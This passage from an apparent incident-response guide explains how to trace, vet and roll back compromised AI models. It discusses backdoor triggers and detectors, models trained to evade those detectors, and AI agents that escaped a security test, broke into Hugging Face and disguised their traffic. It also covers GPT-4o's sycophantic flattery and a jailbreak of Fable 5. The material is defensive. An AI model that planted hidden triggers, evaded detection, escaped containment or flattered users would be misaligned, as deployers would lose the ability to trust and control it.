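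Deliberate disguise is a bigger threat to the query tests. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the supplier is not trying to evade detection. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from a public exam collection and suggest using private ones, because a supplier could train its model to answer the public questions differently. This matters little to an insurer investigating an honest supplier with poor records. But if a supplier denies using the model, a negative result is only weak evidence that it is telling the truth.

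Weight comparison cannot trace a distilled model to its teacher, because the student can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore define the two models as independent. Stemma's trial included distilled models, but they had also started from weights in the family they were tested against, so its success is little evidence that it would work on a student trained only on a teacher's answers. Outsiders also can hardly measure how much ability a distillation campaign transfers, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

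A result of "independent" rules out only that the model inherited weights from the compromised one. The model may still have acquired the problem by training on examples the compromised model wrote.

### One true parent among ten thousand

All these figures describe a test of one pair. They mean something quite different when a team searches a registry for an unknown parent.

Suppose an engineer compares the branch-office model with 10,000 candidates, exactly one of which is its parent, using a test with a 1% false positive rate. The test will wrongly match about 100 of the other 9,999 candidates. If it detects true parents 87.8% of the time, as Stemma did with related pairs, there will be roughly 101 matches in total. The parent will probably be among them, but any given match will have less than a 1% chance of being the parent.

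| Candidates, including one true parent | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. The best remedy is to shorten the list of candidates before testing. Comparing designs and tokenizers rules out most models in a registry within minutes, and checking upload dates rules out more.

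A stricter threshold also helps if the test's error rate is known at that threshold. For 10,000 comparisons, a team that wants at most a 5% risk of any false match needs p-values below 5 in a million. The weight test gives p-values well below that for related models. A query test whose error rate was estimated from 672 unrelated pairs can't be shown to meet this threshold, because that is too few pairs to measure such a low error rate.

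Even a perfect test for shared ancestry would return a long list of relatives for a model from a large family such as Qwen. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 Qwen-derived models on Hugging Face.

Incidents are usually easier than this because the notice already names the compromised model. If the insurer has 40 unexplained models and tests each against that one, a 1% false positive rate produces 0.4 false matches on average, so the team can check every match by hand.

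### Acting on a match

The insurer needs stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to undo. A match from a 38-second query test is enough to justify switching off the branch-office model for a day, because that does little harm and is easily reversed. Retraining the call-centre tool or accusing a supplier of concealing a model's origin is more serious and harder to undo, so the team should first have a weight comparison that separates the altered version from the clean one, or a document or admission that names the parent model.

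Engineers should not return a suspect model to service just because a test finds no match. The test may have missed the link, and a distilled model could have learned the bad behaviour even if the negative result is correct. Engineers can, however, examine the models that matched first.

An organiser can rehearse this by marking a model, fine-tuning it, deleting the records of the fine-tuned version and asking the team to identify its parent. The mark has to be a change to some of the model's weights, since a note at the top of the file would not carry over to its descendants. The exercise also needs two decoys, one fine-tuned from a clean sibling of the marked model and one unrelated model of the same design. The team should report each model as "descended from the marked version", "related, parent unknown" or "no link found". If it puts the clean sibling's child in the first group, it has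 mistaken similarity for descent, and the same mistake in a real incident would shut down a healthy system.

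## Choosing a version to return to and checking that it is clean

Once the insurer knows which of its models descend from the altered upload, it has to decide what to replace them with. The version just before the bad one, which is the obvious choice, may be bad too, because the attacker may have had access to the developer's account for weeks before anyone noticed and could have changed anything that appeared during that time.

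### Dating the earliest possible compromise

Suppose the registry's notice arrives on 20 April, and the developer's records give this history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Oldest surviving login record |
| 15 February | Version 1.1 appears |
| 3 March | First login the developer cannot explain |
| 8 March | Version 1.2 appears |
| 18 March | Version 1.3, the altered one, appears |
| 20 March | The insurer downloads version 1.3 |
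| 20 April | The notice arrives |

The last known good version is 1.1, because a stranger could already log in when version 1.2 appeared, although nobody has found anything wrong with 1.2. The developer could still clear version 1.2 by comparing it with the original on a training machine that the attacker never reached. If the login records went back only to 10 March, they could not show whether a stranger had logged in earlier, and even version 1.1 would need other evidence that it was clean.

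These dates can be far apart, as they were in two of the attacks described earlier. The key used against LiteLLM in October 2026 had been public since May, five months before the malicious release. In the largest malicious GGUF campaign on Hugging Face, the hidden program was in the files before the template change that activated it. A team that went back to the revision before that change would have reinstalled the dormant malware.

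Dating the compromise this strictly can leave no version to return to. If a key has been public for a year, every release from that year is suspect. The team then needs a version that someone has since examined, as LiteLLM's maintainers examined their older releases. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the team may have to go back to a copy of the model saved partway through training.

An organiser can test this judgement by giving the team a login history like the one above and asking which version it would restore. A team that picks version 1.2 has based its choice on the first known damage instead of the first possible access.

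### Evidence the attacker could not change

Version 1.1 is a good choice only if the file available today is the one the developer published in February. An attacker who controls the account may be able to replace an old version, which would also change the digest on its page.

The best evidence is a copy that someone saved before 3 March and has kept offline since. A digest recorded elsewhere before that date is nearly as good, because the insurer can download the file from anywhere and check it against the digest. The insurer began using the model only in March, so it has neither. It can ask the developer for an offline backup, or ask for the logged digest from another customer who downloaded version 1.1 in February.

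A registry's signature doesn't show that a version is clean, because a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

Engineers should also compute the digest themselves instead of assuming their software has done so. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would notice a compromised registry adding malicious code to legitimate packages. Only two checked everything they fetched, and under default settings more than half had no lockfile that would have caught the tampering.

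### Fixes that an older version lacks

Going back to an older version is safer against the attacker but loses more improvements. Suppose version 1.1 of an insurer's model sorts 93% of claims letters correctly and version 1.3 sorts 96%. If 2,000 letters arrive each day, version 1.1 will misfile 60 more of them. Staff can correct those, so the insurer should accept the loss.

The choice is harder if the older version has a security flaw that attackers already know how to use. Engineers can often apply a later code fix to the old release, but they can't do this with a model's weights, because a correction learned in training is spread across them. They can instead limit the damage, for example by filtering the model's answers or cutting its access to customer records.

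The team should also revert only what it has to. If only the weights are compromised, the insurer can keep its current software libraries, provided they still work with the older model. The team can also use an older version temporarily, until somebody has cleared a newer one.

### What Hugging Face could vouch for after its breach

If someone breaks into the registry itself, every version it offers may be compromised. Hugging Face faced this in July 2026, when AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI security test broke into its systems. The first action investigators recovered was on 9 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

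Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, made a stronger claim about the company's own software than about its users' files. It described the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean", but reported only "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company gave more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

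| What Hugging Face examined | What it found | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and packages | They matched the expected digests | Whether the attacker could also have changed the expected digests |
| Source code and release workflows | No unauthorised change in released software | Changes that never reached a release |
| An internal database | The agents read it but did not write to it | Activity on machines outside the examination |
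| Public models and datasets | No sign of tampering | Actions missing from the logs, and changes made with users' own credentials |

The first three findings come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and the plain-English account. The digest comparison is the strongest evidence of the four because it is based on the files themselves. The finding on public models is based largely on a reconstruction of what the agents did.

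Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events for that reconstruction, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. A response team should choose and test such a model before an incident.

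The first results came quickly but were incomplete. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had disguised their traffic. The detailed timeline appeared eleven days after the disclosure, and Hugging Face later corrected parts of it. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The summary is still more definite than the first notice, stating that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

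Changes an intruder makes with a user's own credentials are the hardest to rule out, because they look like the user's work. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says that on 10 July an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that they allowed changes to files. Agents had also used six other exposed credentials to create a repository on 26 May, though OpenAI considers that activity unrelated. For models from those accounts, the earliest possible date of compromise is therefore when the credentials became public, not 9 July, since anyone could have used them from then on.

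OpenAI's report also shows why such findings need careful wording. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI says that an agent modified a private code repository and proposed a change, but that the proposal was closed, its branch was deleted and nothing was released. These statements are consistent if the review's finding covers only released code, as the plain-English account describes it, but not if it covers every change ever made.

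A registry's operator can vouch for software it built and confirm that a stored file matches the one uploaded, but it can't know what each owner meant to upload. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models and 1.5 million datasets, so only the owners could check every change. The company asked users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. A deployer who had recorded a model's digest before July could check the file against it without waiting for Hugging Face or the model's owner.

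Hugging Face's findings are strong enough to justify continuing to download from it for most uses. OpenAI worked partly from different records and also found that the altered code never reached a release. For a system that could do serious harm, a deployer should prefer a version whose digest someone outside Hugging Face recorded before the breach.

### Digests and file scans

After choosing a candidate, the team checks it, starting with the quickest tests. It first compares the digest of every file, including the tokenizer, chat template and any adapter, with the independent record. A match takes seconds to confirm and shows that nobody has changed the files since that record was made, but not whether they were safe then.

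A file scan looks for code that could harm the machine. For a pickle file, the scanner reads the stored instructions without running them and flags any that could start a program or open a network connection. The scan should also cover scripts and chat templates.

A size check can find data hidden after the weights. A model with 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes, plus a small amount for settings and the tokenizer. If the file is 14.3 gigabytes, the engineer has to explain the extra 0.3 gigabytes. The engineer should run this check on an isolated machine before anyone loads the model.

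Scanners of this kind can't find backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) proposes a separate scanner for those backdoors, which is described below.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Regression tests check whether the older version still does its job. The insurer can take letters that staff have sorted by hand, run them through the candidate, and compare its results with theirs. It should test the whole release together, including any adapter and the chat template.

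Suppose the candidate handles 3,000 test letters without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of serious failures. For 3,000 letters the limit is 0.1%, which would still allow two serious failures a day at 2,000 letters a day. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 letters without a failure.

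The calculation holds only if the test letters are a random sample of the kind the system will receive. Three thousand letters about car accidents prove little about how the system handles flood claims, and slightly reworded copies of a single letter prove little about how it handles any others.

Random testing is nearly useless against a hidden trigger. One small model in the research below has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which gives about 2.4 billion possible two-token phrases. If each test letter is 100 tokens long, the 3,000 letters contain at most 297,000 of these, or about one in 8,000. And an attacker will pick a phrase that ordinary letters don't contain.

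The 0.1% limit may still be correct even if the model has a backdoor, because almost no genuine letter contains the phrase that triggers it. But an attacker can put that phrase in every letter they send. For the same reason, the six months of good service in CISA's fictional spam-filter case would show that the earlier version worked on ordinary mail, but would not rule out a backdoor.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

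Backdoor detectors search for the trigger without guessing at random. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which can make it repeat parts of its training data.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from the text that comes back.
3. It tests each phrase for signs of a trigger. The model may focus on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers may become much less varied.
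4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. It can't examine a model available only through an API, because it requires the model's files.

In Microsoft's trial, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. When the backdoor instead made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

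These figures are among the best for any published detector, but the trial was small. By the same calculation as for the test letters, no false alarms in 13 models only rules out a false alarm rate above about 21%. Still, if the insurer thought there was a 5% chance that version 1.2 had such a backdoor, a clean scan would lower it to about 0.6%. That assumes the attacker used the kind of backdoor in the trial.

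An attacker can choose a trigger with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had it generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether it would leak the trigger, which Microsoft's method relies on. Only one text was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling idea, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that the scanner could easily miss a trigger defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the bad behaviour was, could recover such triggers in toy examples but not in more realistic settings.

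#### Reading the trigger from the weights

A rollback team often has the base model and several clean versions fine-tuned from it, which other investigators lack. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses such models to look for a trigger without running the suspect model.

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to see what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. These scores are of little use alone because two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base give very similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its normal range in at least five clean models. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

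On two small models, the method's top choice was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also worked against several attackers who avoided changing the layers it reads. But when Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, it failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before. The results don't extend much beyond a billion weights, and the method doesn't work if the base model is compromised.

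Differences in training can also cause false alarms. An early form of the method flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from those of the reference models. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none. A team also cannot use the result to repair a model. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

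There may be no complete way to check that a model is clean. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, in some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Backdoors learned from poisoned examples may be easier to detect.

#### Adapters

Adapters are small, and people often install them with little checking. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in an adapter's weights. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights each. For each base model, the researchers needed 400 clean adapters to learn what was normal, which is more than most organisations have.

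The results also don't carry over easily to larger models. Khilar cites work in which weight-based detection perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a model with 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that tests of an adapter's behaviour transferred between base models without adjustment, while tests of its weights did not. But behaviour tests have to use inputs similar to the trigger. An adapter trained to misbehave at one specific reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document, did so at any RFC reference. It did not misbehave at ISO or NIST standards references written in the same form, so a tester who tried only those would have found nothing.

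#### Models behind an API, and false alarms

If the insurer can only send prompts, it has weaker options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt, so that the model might drift towards its trigger. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models.

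At that average rate, about 138 rounds would give a 95% chance of finding a trigger, but also a 21% chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model. Detection varied widely between models, so the search might take far longer to find a particular backdoor, or might never find it.

An alarm needs checking by hand. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried candidate tokens one by one on backdoored models and could recover single-token triggers wherever the backdoor worked. But many other tokens also made the models misbehave because they acted as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training), and in one model the real trigger ranked 345th.

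### How much evidence is enough

Evidence about a version's history is more reliable than evidence from inspecting it. If a version matches a digest recorded before the earliest possible compromise, it has not been changed since, even in ways no detector can find. A backdoor scan can rule out only the triggers it recognises. How much of each kind of evidence the insurer needs depends on what the system can do without human review and whether outsiders can send it text that might contain a trigger.

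| System | Evidence needed before it returns to service |
|---|---|
| Drafts internal memos that staff read before use | A version from before the earliest possible compromise, a matching digest from the registry, and a clean file scan |
| Sorts letters from the public, with staff able to correct mistakes | The same, but with a digest recorded outside the attacker's reach, and about 3,000 test letters without a serious failure |
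| Pays claims without human approval | All of the above, a backdoor scan with no unexplained alarms, and a limit on each payment |

If the only available version was created after the earliest possible compromise, a clean backdoor scan is not enough for the second or third system. The insurer can return that version to service with a person approving every decision, switch to an unrelated model, or keep the system off. For the memo tool, a clean scan and a week of close supervision would be reasonable, because a hidden trigger there could do little harm before somebody noticed it.

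## Reverting models you run and models a supplier runs

An insurer that runs its own model can load an approved older version the same day. If a supplier runs the model, the insurer has no copy to load, so it must either ask the supplier to bring back the old version or send its requests to a different model.

### On the organisation's own machines

For a system such as the claims sorter, engineers work in this order.

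1. They block the bad digest, both in the internal registry and in the software that loads models on each server. Many systems start extra servers when demand rises, and without the block a new server could load the bad file while engineers are still replacing it elsewhere.
2. They redirect traffic away from the affected servers, either to a standby model or to staff who sort letters by hand.
3. They copy the old weights to each server, check the digest and load them.
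4. They restore the tokenizer, chat template and adapters that belong to those weights. If the newer tokenizer turns "flood" into the number 512, and the old model learned 512 as "theft", the old model will file flood claims as thefts.
5. They clear the caches. Some servers save finished answers to common questions, and some save the model's partial work on the instructions that begin every request. Either kind can carry results from the bad weights into the restored service.
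6. They test the whole release on letters that staff have already sorted.
7. They send it a small share of real letters, perhaps 5%, watch the results for an hour, and then send it the rest.

Automatic deployment tools can undo a rollback. Many of them keep the most recent version ready and switch back to it if a new release fails a health check. Here the most recent version is the compromised one, so if version 1.1 starts slowly, the tool may automatically put version 1.3 back into service. The block in step 1 prevents this only if the loading software enforces it. An organiser can test this in a drill by using a harmless marked file as the bad version and making the health check fail on purpose.

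Copying the weights is usually quick. A model with 350 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 700 gigabytes, or 5,600 gigabits. Copying it to one server over an otherwise idle link of 10 gigabits a second takes 560 seconds, a little over nine minutes. If 20 servers fetch the file over the same link, they need more than three hours, so the time measured in a drill that restores one server can be far too low for all of them. Keeping the previous release on each server's own disk avoids the copying, although engineers still have to check its digest.

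### What an older version of the model does not bring back

An adapter trained on the compromised base model may not work on the original, because it stores changes to the compromised model's weights. Suppose a weight was 0.310 in the original model and 0.350 in the compromised one, and the insurer's training moved it to 0.380. The adapter stores only that last change, +0.030. On the original model it produces 0.340, which nobody has tested. The result may be good enough, or the insurer may have to retrain the adapter. If the insurer kept an older adapter made for the original model, it can use that one in the meantime.

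Search indexes cause longer delays. A system that looks up documents often uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from two embedding models are not comparable, so if the insurer has to replace a compromised embedding model, it also has to process every passage again. At 2,000 passages a second, 100 million passages take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Until then, the tool has to stay off or use keyword search instead.

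The insurer can avoid most of the wait by keeping the previous index for a while after each change of embedding model. If each list holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, the spare index takes up about 410 gigabytes. During the rollback, engineers process only the passages added since the change, which takes 25 minutes for three million passages. They also have to remove from the old index any documents that staff have deleted since the change, or the rollback will bring them back.

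The altered model sorted 2,000 letters a day between 20 March and 20 April, and all 62,000 still need rechecking. The insurer can run them through version 1.1 and have people read only those on which the two versions disagree. If that leaves 5,000 letters at two minutes each, the checking takes about 167 hours, or a week's work for four people. A few letters may already have led to a payment or a refusal, which restoring the old model doesn't reverse. If the insurer used any of the stored answers as training examples, it has to treat those examples as a compromised dataset.

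### When a supplier runs the model

A dated model name stays fixed only until the supplier retires that version. Two of Anthropic's dated models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, stopped accepting requests at 9 a.m. Pacific time on 15 June 2026. Claude Marketplaces (2026), a newsletter for users of those models, warned that requests would return errors, with no automatic switch to a successor. It suggested that users search their code for "20250514", the date in both models' names, to find every program that needed changing.

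A company that buys access through an intermediary has to follow the intermediary's schedule as well. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant offers models from several suppliers, announced on 31 March that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4 on 6 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. It suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead and warned that a company's administrators might have to enable the replacement first. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) gave 32 days' notice that it would drop Sonnet 4.6 and five other models. A business customer that switched to Sonnet 4.6 on the last possible day had less than four months before it had to move again.

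The customer therefore needs a fallback model that is ready to take over and has its own instructions. Suppose the claims sorter's instructions ask for a category, and the usual model answers "flood". The fallback might answer "This appears to be a flood claim." A person would accept either answer, but a program that expects a single word would reject the second or put the letter in the wrong queue. Other models may refuse letters that describe injuries or fail to follow long ones. Engineers can find these problems beforehand by running the same test letters through the fallback, and can then rewrite its instructions until the results are acceptable. They should repeat the test whenever either model changes, and note the fallback's retirement date.

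### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-known rollback of a supplier's model involved no attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

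On Tuesday 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). This was about five days after the release began.

OpenAI needed a day to switch back, even though it had the old version, the machines and the staff. It says it took that long to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A day is a fair guide for a careful rollback of a very large service, but OpenAI might have moved faster in an emergency, such as a model stealing passwords. The prompt change is worth copying because it reached users sooner than the old weights could. It only reduced the bad behaviour, though, so a drill should record it as a partial measure and keep timing the restore until the old version is back.

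OpenAI spent most of the five days noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Customers had even less information. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail. A customer whose results changed that Friday could easily have spent the weekend looking for a fault in their own software.

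### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models within hours, and its customers could do nothing to delay the withdrawal. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government was worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

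The software developer Willison (2026) wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. His log, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, shows when his own access ended. The other times come from Anthropic and from copies of the companies' status notices.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
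| 20:50 | Anthropic's status page reports the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 21:01 | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps | 3 h 40 min |
| 21:59 | The API rejects Willison's request | 4 h 38 min |
| 13 June, 04:25 | Netlify, a web host that passes requests on to AI models, reports that Fable 5 requests are failing | 11 h 4 min |

The status notice, preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), went up 69 minutes before Willison lost access. A customer timing the containment of a model withdrawn as unsafe would therefore have recorded too short a time by stopping the clock at the notice. Willison's log covers only one account, and other people may have lost access earlier or later. A customer can keep a similar log with a few lines of code.

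Netlify's notice came almost six and a half hours after Willison's first error, so anyone relying on it for warning would have learned of the problem from failing requests first. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), which preserves the notice, also shows that Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June. Fable 5 remained unavailable for another two weeks after that.

Customers who bought the models through another company also lost access. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). Amazon's cloud service removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Both companies kept Anthropic's other models running.

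The error message Willison received recommended Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement. The research firm Gartner advised companies to choose their own alternative for each kind of work, from Anthropic or a competitor, instead of relying on a supplier's automatic choice. It also advised them to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. This is good advice, but most companies would struggle to follow it on a Friday night unless they had already tested the alternatives. A company that had set Claude Sonnet 4 as its fallback would have lost that too on the Monday, when Anthropic retired it on schedule.

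Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported the return shortly after midday Eastern time in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, so the outage lasted less than 19 days. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 following government approval on 26 June.

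The restored service also behaved differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A program that asks for Fable 5 may therefore get some answers from another model. Customers should rerun their tests before switching back, even though the model's name is the same, and should log which model produced each answer.

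A company can rehearse such a withdrawal without involving the supplier. Its engineers can set the company's gateway to reject requests for one model, as the API did for Willison, and time how long each service takes to produce acceptable results on its fallback.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute was over contract terms, not tampering. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use them for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

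The case shows how long a large organisation can take to remove a supplier's model, even when its leaders order the removal. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* revealed the first detailed instructions, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) described how the deadline slipped.

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
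|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 6 months | 27 August |
| Memo of 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Memo of 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven, a Palantir data system in which the military had used Claude, had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The remaining work missed the deadline. Sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. By 12 October the Pentagon had confirmed that it had stopped, according to a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). That was 227 days, or about seven and a half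 months, after Hegseth's announcement.

Replacing the software takes up little of this time. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, and that retraining the people who rely on it would take much longer. That estimate probably leaves out the connections to other systems. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

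Passing on the order took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 83 days after the announcement. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, day 132, though some seem to have heard earlier. The contractors then had until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense points out that finding every use is hard because software companies build on one another's products, and a buyer may not know that an application sends requests to Claude. An expert quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) made a similar point about suppliers who must certify that no trace of Anthropic remains.

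The 227 days are a poor estimate of how fast the Pentagon could remove a model that an attacker had compromised. The Pentagon chose to withdraw Claude gradually, allowed exemptions in rare cases, and kept using it in a war while preparing replacements. Contractors also knew that a court might overturn the ban. In an emergency, the Pentagon could presumably have cut off access within a day, but it would have lost whatever had no replacement. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer models, but he was defending his own department's decision.

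When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could switch to another Claude model, probably with modest changes to their instructions. The Pentagon had to give up every Claude model at once, so it needed another company's model. An organisation that can test two fallbacks should choose one from its current supplier and one from a competitor.

### Would removing Chinese open models take years?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open models (covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

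A single company with good records is unlikely to need years to switch models. Loading a different open model takes minutes or hours. Rewriting instructions, retraining adapters and testing the results might take weeks or a few months, if the company kept its training data. Even the Pentagon, with its slow chain of command and classified networks, needed less than eight months.

But the Pentagon's search was easier in one respect, because requests to Claude go to a supplier that keeps accounts and sends bills. A downloaded model leaves no such trail, can run unnoticed on a company's own machines, and may have a new name. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. A company might remove every file called Qwen and still depend on a product built on a Qwen model. Models inside equipment that customers already own may stay there until somebody updates or replaces the equipment.

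The warning is therefore plausible for the economy as a whole, especially without a firm deadline, but much less plausible for any one company. The Pentagon's experience suggests that how long removal takes would depend more on finding the models than on replacing them. A company that uses a Chinese open model can estimate its own time by rebuilding one typical service on a different base model and recording the hours.

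### What to ask of suppliers

Customers need notice before a model changes or disappears. GitHub has been giving about a month. Under its deprecation policy, as published in 2025, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A notice period would not have helped Fable 5's customers, because the government's order took effect immediately, so a contract should also require the supplier to alert a monitored address as soon as it suspends a model. The notice should cover changes to safety filters as well as weights. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in a blog post that it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, but that statement gives customers no contractual right to notice.

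The customer should also ask the supplier to keep the previous version available for a fixed period, such as 90 days after its replacement is released. A commitment to keep the weights is not enough. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't entitle customers to use a retired model. When GitHub dropped Claude Sonnet 4.6, it kept the model available to individual subscribers on annual plans but not to business customers.

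European financial firms have the strongest rights to a supplier's help. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and similar firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The supplier must help when an incident affects its service, free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect it, allow a transition period when the customer leaves, and cooperate in tests that imitate a real attack. The law does not mention earlier versions of a model or rollback drills, so even a European insurer has to negotiate those separately.

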